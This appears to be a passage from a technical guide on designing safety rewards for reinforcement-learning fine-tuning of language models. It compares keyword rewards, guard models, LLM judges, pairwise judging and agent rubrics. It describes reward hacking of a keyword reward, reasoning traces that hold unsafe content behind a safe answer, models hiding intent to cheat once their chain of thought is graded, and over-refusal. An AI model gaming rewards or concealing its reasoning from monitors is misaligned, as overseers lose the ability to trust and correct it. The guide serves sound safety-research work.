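Qwen3Guard, the guard model that Wen and colleagues use, also has a middle label, "controversial", which they count as harmful. This is reasonable for a developer who prefers false alarms to missed harm, but it penalizes a borderline response as much as a fully harmful one. The accuracy of guard models' labels is a further problem.

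### Scoring the refusal or scoring the harm

Much safety training has rewarded models for refusing the prompts that the developer decided they should refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how this fails, using OpenAI's own o3 model. They used two prompts to ask o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

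Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to refusal training, which focuses on a prompt's implied intent. This is a serious weakness in adversarial fine-tuning, where the attacker hides that intent, because a policy that has learned to recognize suspicious wording has little protection against a prompt without any.

Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores the output. For each response $i$, one reward model gives a safety score $s_i$ and another a helpfulness score $h_i$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

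$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

The safety score is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and an intermediate value for a borderline one. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a constructive alternative. A high mark on either is enough for a high helpfulness score $h_i$.

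To use invented numbers for the café owner's request, a bare refusal might get a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. The offer of an advertisement might get 1 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.5. The false review gets 0 however well it is written. The policy still learns not to write the review, but it also learns to offer the advertisement rather than just refuse. The rules of Liu and colleagues rank those two responses in the opposite order.

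How strictly the product penalizes partly unsafe responses depends on their safety scores. If a list of plausible false claims got 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, its reward would be 0.54, higher than the advertisement's. A developer who copies this rule should therefore make the safety score fall steeply as soon as a response contains anything usable.

Scoring the output also requires a definition of harmful output. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, the test was whether the prompt was a request for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the revised policy, the test is "meaningful facilitation", meaning that the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, a model may give a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft but no operational detail. The model should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm, even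 when the information would otherwise be acceptable, so a scorer that checks only for dangerous detail would miss some violations.

Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The models differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

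The unsafe responses that remained were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

The helpfulness gain on malicious prompts should be discounted somewhat. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with some safety education 2, so a model can gain a point by adding a paragraph of advice. The controlled experiment also changed the supervised examples along with the reward, so the results can't be credited to $h \cdot s$ alone. The safe-completion model also did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think these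 extra failures were probably of low severity.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a middle position, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. For harmful requests that allow no safe partial answer, this approach and safe-completion training produce much the same response. They differ on ambiguous requests, where a firm refusal boundary will turn away some people with legitimate questions.

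For adversarial fine-tuning, scoring harm in the output is better than scoring refusal, because an attacker can disguise a prompt but still needs the answer to contain the harmful content. The refusal label remains useful on benign prompts, where it detects over-refusal. On harmful prompts, a bonus for refusing is justified only where the developer's policy requires a refusal.

### Yes-or-no scores and graded scores

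A yes-or-no scorer sorts responses into safe and unsafe, but Latif and colleagues use a finer scale in training. Their judge grades how far a response fulfils a harmful request, from 1 (no substantive harmful content) to 5 (complete and directly usable), and the formula $(5-g)/4$ converts grade $g$ to a score between 0 and 1. The table applies their scale to the café owner's request. Its last column uses grade 3 as the cutoff between safe and unsafe, the same cutoff they used to sort training prompts by the untrained model's answers.

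| Grade | Response | Graded score | Yes-or-no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines and offers an advertisement instead | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | Declines, but mentions that naming a dish makes a review more believable | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | Lists in general terms what the review could claim, without writing it | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | Writes most of the review, leaving the dish and the date blank | 0.25 | 0 |
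| 5 | Writes the whole review, ready to post | 0.00 | 0 |

The judge's instructions are to grade how fully a response fulfils the request and to ignore its tone. A cheerful refusal still scores 1, and a reluctant answer full of disclaimers scores 4 or 5 if it contains the harmful content. If a response breaks off at the length limit, the judge grades only the harmful content present.

Grades help most when the policy is still bad. Suppose it samples four responses with grades 3, 4, 5 and 5. The yes-or-no scorer gives all of them 0, which gives GRPO no training signal. The graded scores are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, with advantages of about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so the policy moves away from complete reviews. But it also moves towards listing false claims, at least until it starts producing refusals that score higher.

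Later in training, the same precision can cause problems. If all four responses are sound refusals but the judge marks one of them as a 2, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response marked 2 gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were fully harmful. A yes-or-no scorer would have given all four the same score and produced no update. A developer could use all five grades early on and merge grades 1 and 2 once most responses are refusals, but this also removes the pressure to eliminate small leaks.

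The formula spaces the grades evenly, so going from 1 to 2 lowers the score as much as going from 4 to 5. But a review with the dish and date left blank is nearly as useful to the café owner as a complete one. A developer can instead assign the five grades scores of 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.

The scale also doesn't reflect how serious the request is, so a complete fake review and complete instructions for a weapon both score 0. This matters little in GRPO, which cancels any difference in scale between prompts. It matters more when the baseline comes from a whole batch, as in REINFORCE++, or when responses are selected for supervised training using a fixed threshold.

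Some developers get a continuous score more easily by using a guard model's predicted probability that a response is safe. This probability measures the classifier's confidence rather than the degree of harm. A mildly rude reply that clearly breaks the rules may score 0.05, while a dangerous answer in unfamiliar vocabulary scores 0.5.

The scorer's definition should also specify what it returns when the judge fails. Latif and colleagues retry a failed call and then assign the worst grade, which gives a reward of 0. That avoids rewarding harmful text, but if the call fails for one of four good refusals in a group, that refusal gets the same −1.73. Leaving the response out of the group would be better.

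A graded score does not guarantee that training will work. With this reward, GRPO lowered VibeThinker-3B's rate of unsafe responses only from 15.4% to 15.2%. A different algorithm, which tries random changes to the model's weights and moves towards those that score well, reached 9.9% with the same scale. The two runs used different prompts and amounts of sampling, and Latif and colleagues did not test a yes-or-no reward. It is therefore unknown how much the grades contributed.

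### Which text the scorer reads

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, can contain harmful material even when the answer is a refusal. For example, a model might draft the entire false review, then reconsider and decline. If the scorer evaluates only the answer, this response gets the maximum score.

Latif and colleagues score the trace because users of open models can normally read it. The answer counts for three quarters of the reward and the trace for one quarter:

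$$r = 0.75\,\frac{5-g_{\text{answer}}}{4} + 0.25\,\frac{5-g_{\text{trace}}}{4}$$

If the model drafts the full review and then declines, the answer is graded 1, the trace is graded 5, and the reward is 0.75. The problem is common in some models. VibeThinker-3B's traces contained unsafe material in 20.8% of responses to one test set, slightly more often than its answers did. The judge in that test sees only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of long texts, so it can miss harmful material in the middle of a trace.

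Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, go further and reward the model for recognizing harm early in its reasoning. They were concerned about responses in which the trace and the answer disagree, usually because unsafe reasoning precedes a safe answer. They call this deceptive safety alignment, though disagreement alone doesn't prove deception. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the trace and the answer disagreed in 26.2% of responses to a set of harmful requests. When an attacker supplied the opening of the trace, that model's rate barely changed, but the rates of the other four models they tested rose, including from 2.6% to 33.2% in one 8-billion-parameter model.

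Their method, SARA, uses this reward for harmful prompts:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{trace}}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

$R_{\text{trace}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$ are a guard model's safety scores for the trace and the answer, and $N$ is the number of sentences in the trace. An LLM judge finds the first sentence that both recognizes the harmful intent and acts on it by refusing, stopping or redirecting, and $k$ is the number of sentences before it. If this is the third sentence of a ten-sentence trace about the café review, $k$ is 2. With a trace score of 0.9 and an answer score of 1, the reward is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5, or 0.86. If no sentence qualifies, the first term is zero and the reward is at most 0.5.

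Zhou and colleagues tested parts of this reward separately on the 8-billion-parameter model. The figures below are percentages from attacks that supplied the opening of the trace.

| What the reward measured | Safe answers | Trace and answer agree |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the answer only | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| Safety of the trace only | 99.4 | 84.4 |
| Early recognition only | 93.3 | 81.5 |
| Full SARA reward | 97.4 | 85.3 |

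The full reward produced the best agreement but fewer safe answers than the answer-only reward, both under attack and on ordinary harmful prompts (95.4% against 98.8%). Scoring the trace for harmful content achieved nearly all of the gain in agreement by itself. It did not reduce answer safety under attack, and reduced it by 1.4 points on ordinary prompts. This evidence comes from one model, but it suggests that the reward for early recognition adds little to agreement and may make answers less safe.

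A policy can also easily get the maximum reward for early recognition without reasoning any better, by beginning every trace on a suspicious prompt with "This is harmful, so I will refuse."

OpenAI aims to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, for a related reason. It uses chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, both in training and after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. If a grader penalizes such statements, the model can raise its reward by omitting them while continuing to cheat. The reward models that Yuan and colleagues use therefore see only the prompt and the final response. Yuan and colleagues shape the reasoning through supervised training on examples in which a model consults the safety policy before it answers.

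OpenAI accidentally broke this rule when graders saw chains of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It looked for damage and concluded that these particular incidents were not a great worry. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review, mostly agrees with the analysis. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who has made the same mistake, but it is much weaker support for deliberately rewarding the content of the trace at every step, as SARA does.

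Whether to score the trace as well as the answer depends mainly on who reads the trace. If users will see it, harmful material there can do as much damage as in the answer, so the scorer should read both. It should look only for harmful content and give no bonus for statements of good intent. If the trace stays hidden and the developer relies on it to catch misbehaviour, the scorer should read only the answer. The code has to remove the trace before calling the scorer, since many guard models and judges will grade whatever text they receive. Liu and colleagues leave out the private reasoning of both the attacker and the defender when assigning safety labels.

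## Choosing the classifier, reward model or judge that gives the score

After the developer defines what counts as safe, a program has to apply that definition to every response the policy writes. For a chat model, the best first choice is usually a guard model running on the developer's own hardware. It is cheap to run, it was trained for this task, and its label converts easily into a score from 0 to 1. A developer whose rules differ from the guard model's will need an LLM judge with a rubric. For an agent, which acts through software tools, the scorer should also check the tool calls.

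| Scorer | How it produces a number | Cost | Usual input | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Searches for phrases such as "I can't" | Almost nothing | Response | Harm that follows a stock refusal; refusals in other words |
| Moderation API | Returns a score for each harm category | One network request per response | Often a single text | Harm that depends on the request |
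| Guard model | Labels the response safe or unsafe, with a probability | One pass through a small model | Prompt and response | Harms that its own policy permits |
| Preference reward model | Outputs a number learned from comparisons | One pass through a small or medium model | Prompt and response | Whether even the best response is safe |
| LLM judge with a rubric | Gives a grade or answers a list of questions | One or more calls to a large model | Whatever the developer includes | Whatever the rubric omits |
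| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two responses | One call per pair | Prompt and two responses | Whether both are unsafe |

### Keyword matching

The simplest scorer searches each response for stock refusal phrases. *We Fine-Tuned a 3B Model to Refuse Prompt Injections*, by Pappas, describes training a small model with GRPO on this kind of reward. On a malicious prompt, a response scored 1.2 if it contained a refusal phrase and -1.2 if it didn't. On a benign prompt, a response with a refusal phrase scored -0.6, and one without scored between about 1.0 and 1.3, depending on its length. The reward function also subtracted small amounts for words on a separate list of unsafe terms.

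An early version of the refusal list included "I can", so the code counted "I can help you with that" as a refusal and penalized helpful answers to benign prompts. With the reward values above, it would also have given about 1.2 to an answer that began "I can help" and then supplied everything a malicious prompt asked for. The code converted text to lower case and ignored word boundaries, so the entry would even have matched "your Wi-Fi can drop out". Pappas found that the reward became more stable as soon as he removed the phrase.

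Even with a corrected list, a keyword detector misses refusals that are worded differently. When Pappas asked his final model for an easy way to look up someone's credit card limit for fraud, it replied that this was illegal and could lead to criminal charges. That reply was safe but contained none of the listed phrases. The detector found refusals in only 9.7% of the model's replies to 518 malicious prompts. Pappas shows three safe replies that the detector missed, but he did not check the rest by hand, so the model's real rate of safe replies is unknown.

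The opposite error, rewarding a refusal phrase followed by harmful advice, is more dangerous in training because a policy can learn to exploit it. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model with a reward based only on the presence of phrases such as "I am sorry". With ordinary GRPO, the model soon earned almost the maximum reward, but its answers had not become correspondingly safe according to a stricter judge.

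Exact matching is still the right tool for facts that code can verify, such as whether a response is empty or contains a particular account number.

### Moderation APIs

A moderation API is a classifier that a company hosts for others to use. The developer sends it a text and gets back a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as hate, violence and self-harm. Subtracting the highest category score from 1 gives a usable safety score.

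A developer who uses a classifier hosted by another company doesn't need a GPU to run it, but a training run of 1,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses to each, makes 256,000 requests, so rate limits and outages matter. The company may also update the classifier during the run, which would change the reward without any change in the developer's code.

A more basic limitation is that many of these services assess one text at a time, so they can't judge a response in light of its prompt. Their fixed categories may also leave out content the developer wants to prohibit. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) used a moderation model for the easier task of selecting safety-related prompts for training, and used a different system to score the responses.

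### Guard models

Most current guard models are small language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples, in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Given a prompt and a response, the model outputs a safety label, a harm category and a refusal label. One call therefore supplies two of the three labels that Liu and colleagues need for their reward, and a second call on the prompt alone supplies the third.

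The usual measure of a guard model's accuracy is its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the model flags, or 1 minus the missed-harm rate. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The table gives the F1 scores, multiplied by 100, that the Qwen Team measured for Meta's Llama Guard 3, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. PolyGuard is a multilingual test set, SafeRLHF is an English one, and the last column covers the reasoning traces and answers of reasoning models.

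| Guard model | PolyGuard, English | PolyGuard, Arabic | SafeRLHF | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.7 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 72.0 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 74.5 | 44.4 | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B), strict | 79.3 | 78.6 | 69.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B), loose | 77.7 | 78.9 | 64.5 | 80.2 |

The best score on English PolyGuard still leaves many errors. If precision and recall were both 79.3%, the guard model would miss about one in five unsafe responses, and about one in five of its flags would be wrong. WildGuard's score is 30 points lower in Arabic than in English, which matters in adversarial fine-tuning because translating a request is an easy way to disguise it.

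A larger guard model isn't necessarily better. On English PolyGuard in strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 78.4, slightly below the 4-billion version, and the 0.6-billion version scored 75.7. The smallest is therefore a reasonable choice when GPU memory is short. All these figures date from 2025 and come from the team that makes Qwen3Guard, so the ranking is provisional.

### Why guard models disagree

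Some apparent errors are disagreements over what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's two modes are the clearest evidence. Strict mode counts content labeled "controversial" as unsafe, while loose mode counts it as safe. The label covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy of whoever is using the model.

The Qwen Team compared the strict and loose modes on two collections of prompts. On Aegis, which defines harm broadly, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation data set, which is more permissive, it scored 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. The two modes use the same weights and differ only in how they treat the middle label, yet switching from strict to loose lowered the Aegis score by 14.5 points and raised the OpenAI score by 12.4. Like the Qwen model in strict mode, WildGuard scored higher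 on Aegis (89.4) than on OpenAI's data (72.1).

A low benchmark score can mean that a guard model makes mistakes, or that it correctly applies a different policy from the benchmark's. To find out which, the developer has to read some of the cases where the model and the benchmark disagree.

The Qwen Team found that guard models disagree less about responses than about prompts. It attributes this to some data sets allowing borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others block them. This is another reason to score the harm in the response. A reward that also depends on whether the request is harmful, as Liu and colleagues' does, needs the prompt label, on which guard models disagree more.

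The Qwen Team gave the label "controversial" to cases on which two classifiers disagreed. It split its training data into two halves and trained two classifiers on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one tended to call doubtful cases unsafe and the other tended to call them safe. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on. "Controversial" therefore means that a case is near the boundary between safe and unsafe, not that its content is moderately harmful.

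The developer has to choose one mode before training. The averages that the Qwen Team reports for Qwen3Guard use whichever mode scored higher on each test, so they slightly overstate what a single mode achieves. Strict mode, which treats the middle label as Wen and colleagues do, makes over-refusal more likely. The Qwen Team's own training runs confirmed that a guard model's reward needs to be combined with a helpfulness term.

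### Getting a graded score from a guard model

A guard model normally writes its label as text, but just before it does so, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The developer can run the model up to the point where the label begins and read the raw scores, or logits, of the tokens that start "safe" and "unsafe". If these are $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$, the probability of "safe", ignoring all other tokens, is

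$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The difference between the two logits is the log-odds of "safe". A label may have several spellings, such as "Safe" and "safe", and the code should add up their probabilities:

```python
def safe_probability(logits, safe_ids, unsafe_ids):
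    # logits: next-token scores at the position where the label begins
    safe = torch.logsumexp(logits[safe_ids], dim=0)
    unsafe = torch.logsumexp(logits[unsafe_ids], dim=0)
    return torch.sigmoid(safe - unsafe).item()
```

With three labels, the developer can normalize the probabilities over all three and use $p_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{controversial}}$ as the score. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives strict mode, and setting it to 1 gives loose mode. Values in between give borderline responses partial credit.

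These probabilities need to be calibrated. For example, about 90% of the responses that score 0.9 should be safe by the developer's definition. Training a classifier on fixed labels often makes it overconfident, so its probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. F1 scores don't measure this overconfidence because they depend only on the final labels.

Platt scaling, a common remedy, replaces the raw log-odds $\ell$ with $a\ell + b$ before applying $\sigma$. The developer labels a few hundred of the policy's own responses by hand and chooses the $a$ and $b$ that best predict those labels. The next table shows the results with $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.5$ for four responses to the earlier request for a phone script to trick bank customers. The log-odds are invented.

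| Response | Log-odds | Raw score | Advantage | Calibrated score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 8 | 0.9997 | +0.67 | 0.94 | +0.98 |
| Safe partial help | 6 | 0.998 | +0.67 | 0.87 | +0.76 |
| Partial leak | 2 | 0.88 | +0.38 | 0.57 | −0.19 |
| Complete script | −3 | 0.05 | −1.72 | 0.15 | −1.55 |

Calibration keeps the responses in the same order but reverses the sign of the partial leak's advantage. Its raw score of 0.88 is above the group's average, so GRPO makes the partial leak more likely. But responses with log-odds of 2 were safe only 57% of the time in the hand-labelled sample, so with the calibrated score, GRPO makes the partial leak slightly less likely.

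Calibration doesn't stop GRPO from magnifying tiny differences between equally good responses. Rounding scores to one decimal place turns most such differences into ties.

### Preference reward models

Preference reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$ to the prompt $x$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

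$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y')\big)$$

Only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. A reward of 2.3 therefore has no fixed meaning. The reward model might give it to a sound refusal of one prompt and to the least harmful of several bad answers to another.

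GRPO removes such offsets by subtracting the group's mean. But a developer who uses a fixed threshold, a batch-wide baseline or a product of safety and helpfulness scores has to use hand-labelled examples to map the rewards onto a scale from 0 to 1, as for a guard model.

A reward model learns about safety from its training comparisons. Mu and colleagues trained a "helpful-only" reward model on comparisons that contained no unsafe requests, so its training gave it no basis for scoring a refusal above a complete phone script. If the comparisons do include unsafe requests, the scores depend on the annotators' judgment. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured answers to self-harm prompts that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere. A reward model trained on those preferences would reward the number wherever the user lived, and correcting it would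 require new comparisons.

### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge is easier to correct because the developer can edit its instructions. But it costs more per response than a guard model, especially if it is a large commercial model. Its accuracy depends on both the model and the wording of the questions.

Mu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, found that language models are more accurate on narrow questions than when they must apply a long policy in one step. They therefore split the policy into yes-or-no statements called propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental towards the user". A grader model assesses each proposition separately, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature, $\phi_i$. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score from a helpful-only reward model, $R_{\text{rm}}$:

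$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The method fits the weights $w_i$ to examples instead of having a developer guess them. For each prompt that the model should refuse, Mu and colleagues generated one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the prohibited content. They then chose weights that gave the ideal refusal the highest total reward and the prohibited response the lowest. The table illustrates this for the phone-script request with invented numbers, including weights of −4 for complying, +1 for refusing and −1 for being judgmental.

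| Response | Helpfulness reward | Complies | Refuses | Judgmental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete script | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.79 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Brief, polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.41 |

Accurate grading is not enough if the weights are wrong. If the weight for complying were −1 instead of −4, the complete script would score highest, at 2.06, even though the grader had recognized it correctly.

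The method needs few human labels. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand to refine the grader's instructions. Measured against those labels, the grader's average accuracy on the propositions rose with model size, from 44% for the smallest of four models to 68%, 75% and 94%. The smallest model did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing on evenly split yes-or-no questions.

They also got better precision on prohibited content from a grader without safety training. Paulus and colleagues similarly judge their Llama experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model whose tendency to refuse has been removed. Ordinary safety training can interfere with a model's ability to assess harmful text.

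The model that Mu and colleagues trained with these rewards scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness. A model trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8, and one trained on human feedback scored lowest, at 91.7, because it refused too many safe requests. This measure is also called F1, but it describes the trained policy and isn't comparable with the guard models' F1 scores. OpenAI had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, according to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. Many of its rules rewarded a particular style of refusal, and OpenAI's later safe-completion training moved away from that aim. Splitting a policy into narrow questions works just as well when the questions are about harm in the output.

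Wang and colleagues do this with ten questions, which they call facets. Each has its own instructions for the judge and covers an area such as fraud, self-harm, hate speech or dangerous medical advice. For each facet $f$, the code reads the judge's log-odds $S_f$ of "Safe" against "Unsafe", as for a guard model, without having the judge write any text. A response passes if $S_f$ is above 1.0 (a 73% probability of "Safe") on most facets and never below −0.5 (38%).

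The second condition prevents good results on irrelevant facets from hiding a serious failure. A complete phone script might get +4 on nine facets and −3 on fraud. Its average would be high, at 3.3, but it would still fail because of the fraud score.

Responses that fail get −1.0 and those that pass get 1.25. A further question checks whether a safe response is also constructive, for example by suggesting a legal alternative. If it is, the reward rises to 2.5, so the offer to write an advertisement for the café owner would score higher than a bare refusal.

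Scoring ten facets takes ten passes through the judge for every response, though each pass predicts only one token. Wang and colleagues use a frozen copy of Qwen-2.5-14B as the judge and train the same model, so the policy starts out with the same blind spots as its judge. They use GPT-4.1 for the final evaluation, which partly guards against this. Their main experiments compare training objectives, so they don't show how much better ten questions work than one. The main evidence for asking separate questions is Mu and colleagues' experience with narrow propositions.

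### Comparing two responses

All the scorers described so far give each response its own score, called a pointwise reward. The alternative is to show a judge two responses and have it choose between them. Paulus and colleagues use such comparisons in AdvGame, their method for training an attacker and a defender together. They argue that absolute safety scores are hard to verify because safety violations are partly subjective, and that a judge's scale can shift between contexts. A policy can exploit both weaknesses, whereas a judge comparing two responses only has to rank them correctly.

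For each original request, the attacker writes two disguised versions and the defender writes two responses to each. A first check tests whether each disguised version keeps the original meaning. The judge then compares the two responses to each version. It prefers the one that better steers the user towards safe, related information if the original request was harmful, and the more compliant one if it was benign. If the disguise changed the meaning, the judge prefers neither response, and the code picks a winner at random. A third comparison determines which attack did better. The training loss, a form of DPO, uses only the winners and losers.

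To use comparisons with GRPO, a developer can have the judge compare every pair of responses and score each response by the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. Four responses need six comparisons, and eight need 28. If the judge is consistent, the four phone-script responses score 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

However, any four responses that the judge can rank get the same four advantages. If all four contain the complete phone script, the least useful version still gets +1.34. If all four are sound refusals, GRPO still strongly penalizes whichever one the judge ranks last. Like graded scores, comparisons provide a signal when every response is bad but keep changing the policy after every response is acceptable. Allowing the judge to return a tie would reduce the second problem.

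AdvGame's main results don't show whether comparisons are better than pointwise scores. Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to resist attacks noticeably better without losing usefulness, and compared it with a model trained by Liu and colleagues' self-play method, which uses pointwise rewards. But AdvGame also separates the attacker from the defender, gives the attacker a different goal and uses a different training algorithm, any of which could explain an improvement. Paulus and colleagues claim only that comparisons may reduce reward hacking.

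### How the choice changes the trained model

The most direct comparison of scorers comes from agent training. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained the same models with GRPO on the same 2,353 tasks, using three different rewards.

The rule-based reward is 0 or 1. On a harmful task, the agent earns 1 if it refuses and calls no tools. On a benign task, it earns 1 for calling any tool, even the wrong one. The guard-model reward is +1 if Qwen3Guard labels the final response safe and −1 otherwise. The guard model receives the user's instruction and the final response, but not the tool calls.

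The rubric reward, which is Loye and colleagues' own method, covers four areas: the choice of tools, the data passed to them, the final response and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as "must not call the payment tool". Code checks all of them except whether the agent refused, which Qwen3Guard decides because Loye and colleagues consider keyword rules too brittle. Each area gets a score $r_i$ from −1 (no criteria met) to 1 (all met), and the reward is their weighted average:

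$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

On harmful tasks, the weights are 3.0 for tool choice, 0.5 for the data passed to tools, 2.5 for the response and 0 for helpfulness. Suppose an agent told to empty a stranger's bank account makes the transfer, then writes "I can't help with that". If it fails every criterion for tool choice and meets the others, its rubric reward is (−3.0 + 0.5 + 2.5) / 6, or 0. An agent that refuses without touching the account gets 1. The rule-based reward also gives these agents 0 and 1. The guard model receives the same refusal from both, so it gives them the same reward.

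In the results table below, risk is the average failure rate, in percent, on four tests of agent safety, so lower is better. Utility is the score on a test of ordinary tool use.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B: risk | Utility | Qwen3-14B: risk | Utility | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Rules | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | Training failed | 0.0 |
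| Guard model | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | Training failed | 0.0 |
| Rubric | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

All three rewards cut the risk in the Qwen models by roughly half or more. The rubric had a clear advantage on the smaller model. On Qwen3-14B it was only 1.6 points ahead of the rules, which could be chance, since Loye and colleagues repeated only the failed runs with different random seeds. On GLM-4.7-Flash, only the rubric run produced a working agent. The rules and the guard model produced agents that repeated themselves or stopped calling tools with all three seeds.

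The comparison isn't entirely fair to the simpler rewards. The rubric run also penalized empty reasoning traces, which the other two did not, and this may have helped keep its training stable. The guard model's result is partly due to the tool calls missing from its input, and it might have done better with the full record of the agent's actions.

Loye and colleagues also removed one area of the rubric at a time on Qwen3-8B. Removing the criteria for the final response raised risk from 15.9 to 27.9, and removing those for tool choice raised it to 21.6. Removing the criteria for the data passed to tools lowered risk to 9.7 but also lowered utility from 79.5 to 75.7. These last criteria therefore make the agent more useful but increase its measured risk, which a developer would not discover from the total reward.

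The rubrics contain errors. On 200 tasks, rewards from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those of human-corrected versions by 0.11 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of the corrections made the criteria stricter. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same tasks again, the rewards changed by about as much, 0.12. Every response to a task is scored with the same rubric, so this variation doesn't add random noise within a GRPO group. However, an overly lenient criterion will leave the same harmful action unpenalized every time. A developer can find such criteria by reading the rubrics before training, but finding similar errors in a guard model's weights is harder.

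## Combining safety with helpfulness so that the model does not refuse everything

Even a perfectly accurate safety scorer can train a model to refuse everything, because a refusal does no harm. To prevent this, a developer should add a helpfulness score that can't make up for harm, and include training prompts that the model ought to answer.

### Why refusing everything earns the highest safety score

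Suppose a perfect scorer gives 1 to every harmless response and 0 to every harmful one. No policy can average more than 1, and a policy that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" averages exactly 1. If a policy refuses with probability $p$, and its attempts to help are safe with probability $q$, its expected score is

$$p + (1-p)\,q = q + p\,(1-q)$$

As long as some attempts are unsafe, $1-q$ is positive, so the policy can raise its score by refusing more often. If nine attempts in ten are safe, going from never refusing to always refusing raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1.

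The same thing happens within a GRPO group. Suppose the policy generates eight responses to an adversarial prompt: four refusals and four attempts at safe partial help, one of which includes harmful content. The harmful response scores 0 and gets an advantage of −2.65, while the other seven score 1 and get +0.38 each. The advantages sum to +1.51 for the refusals and −1.51 for the attempts, even though three of the four attempts were good. Whatever the attempts have in common, such as opening with "Here's", becomes less likely.

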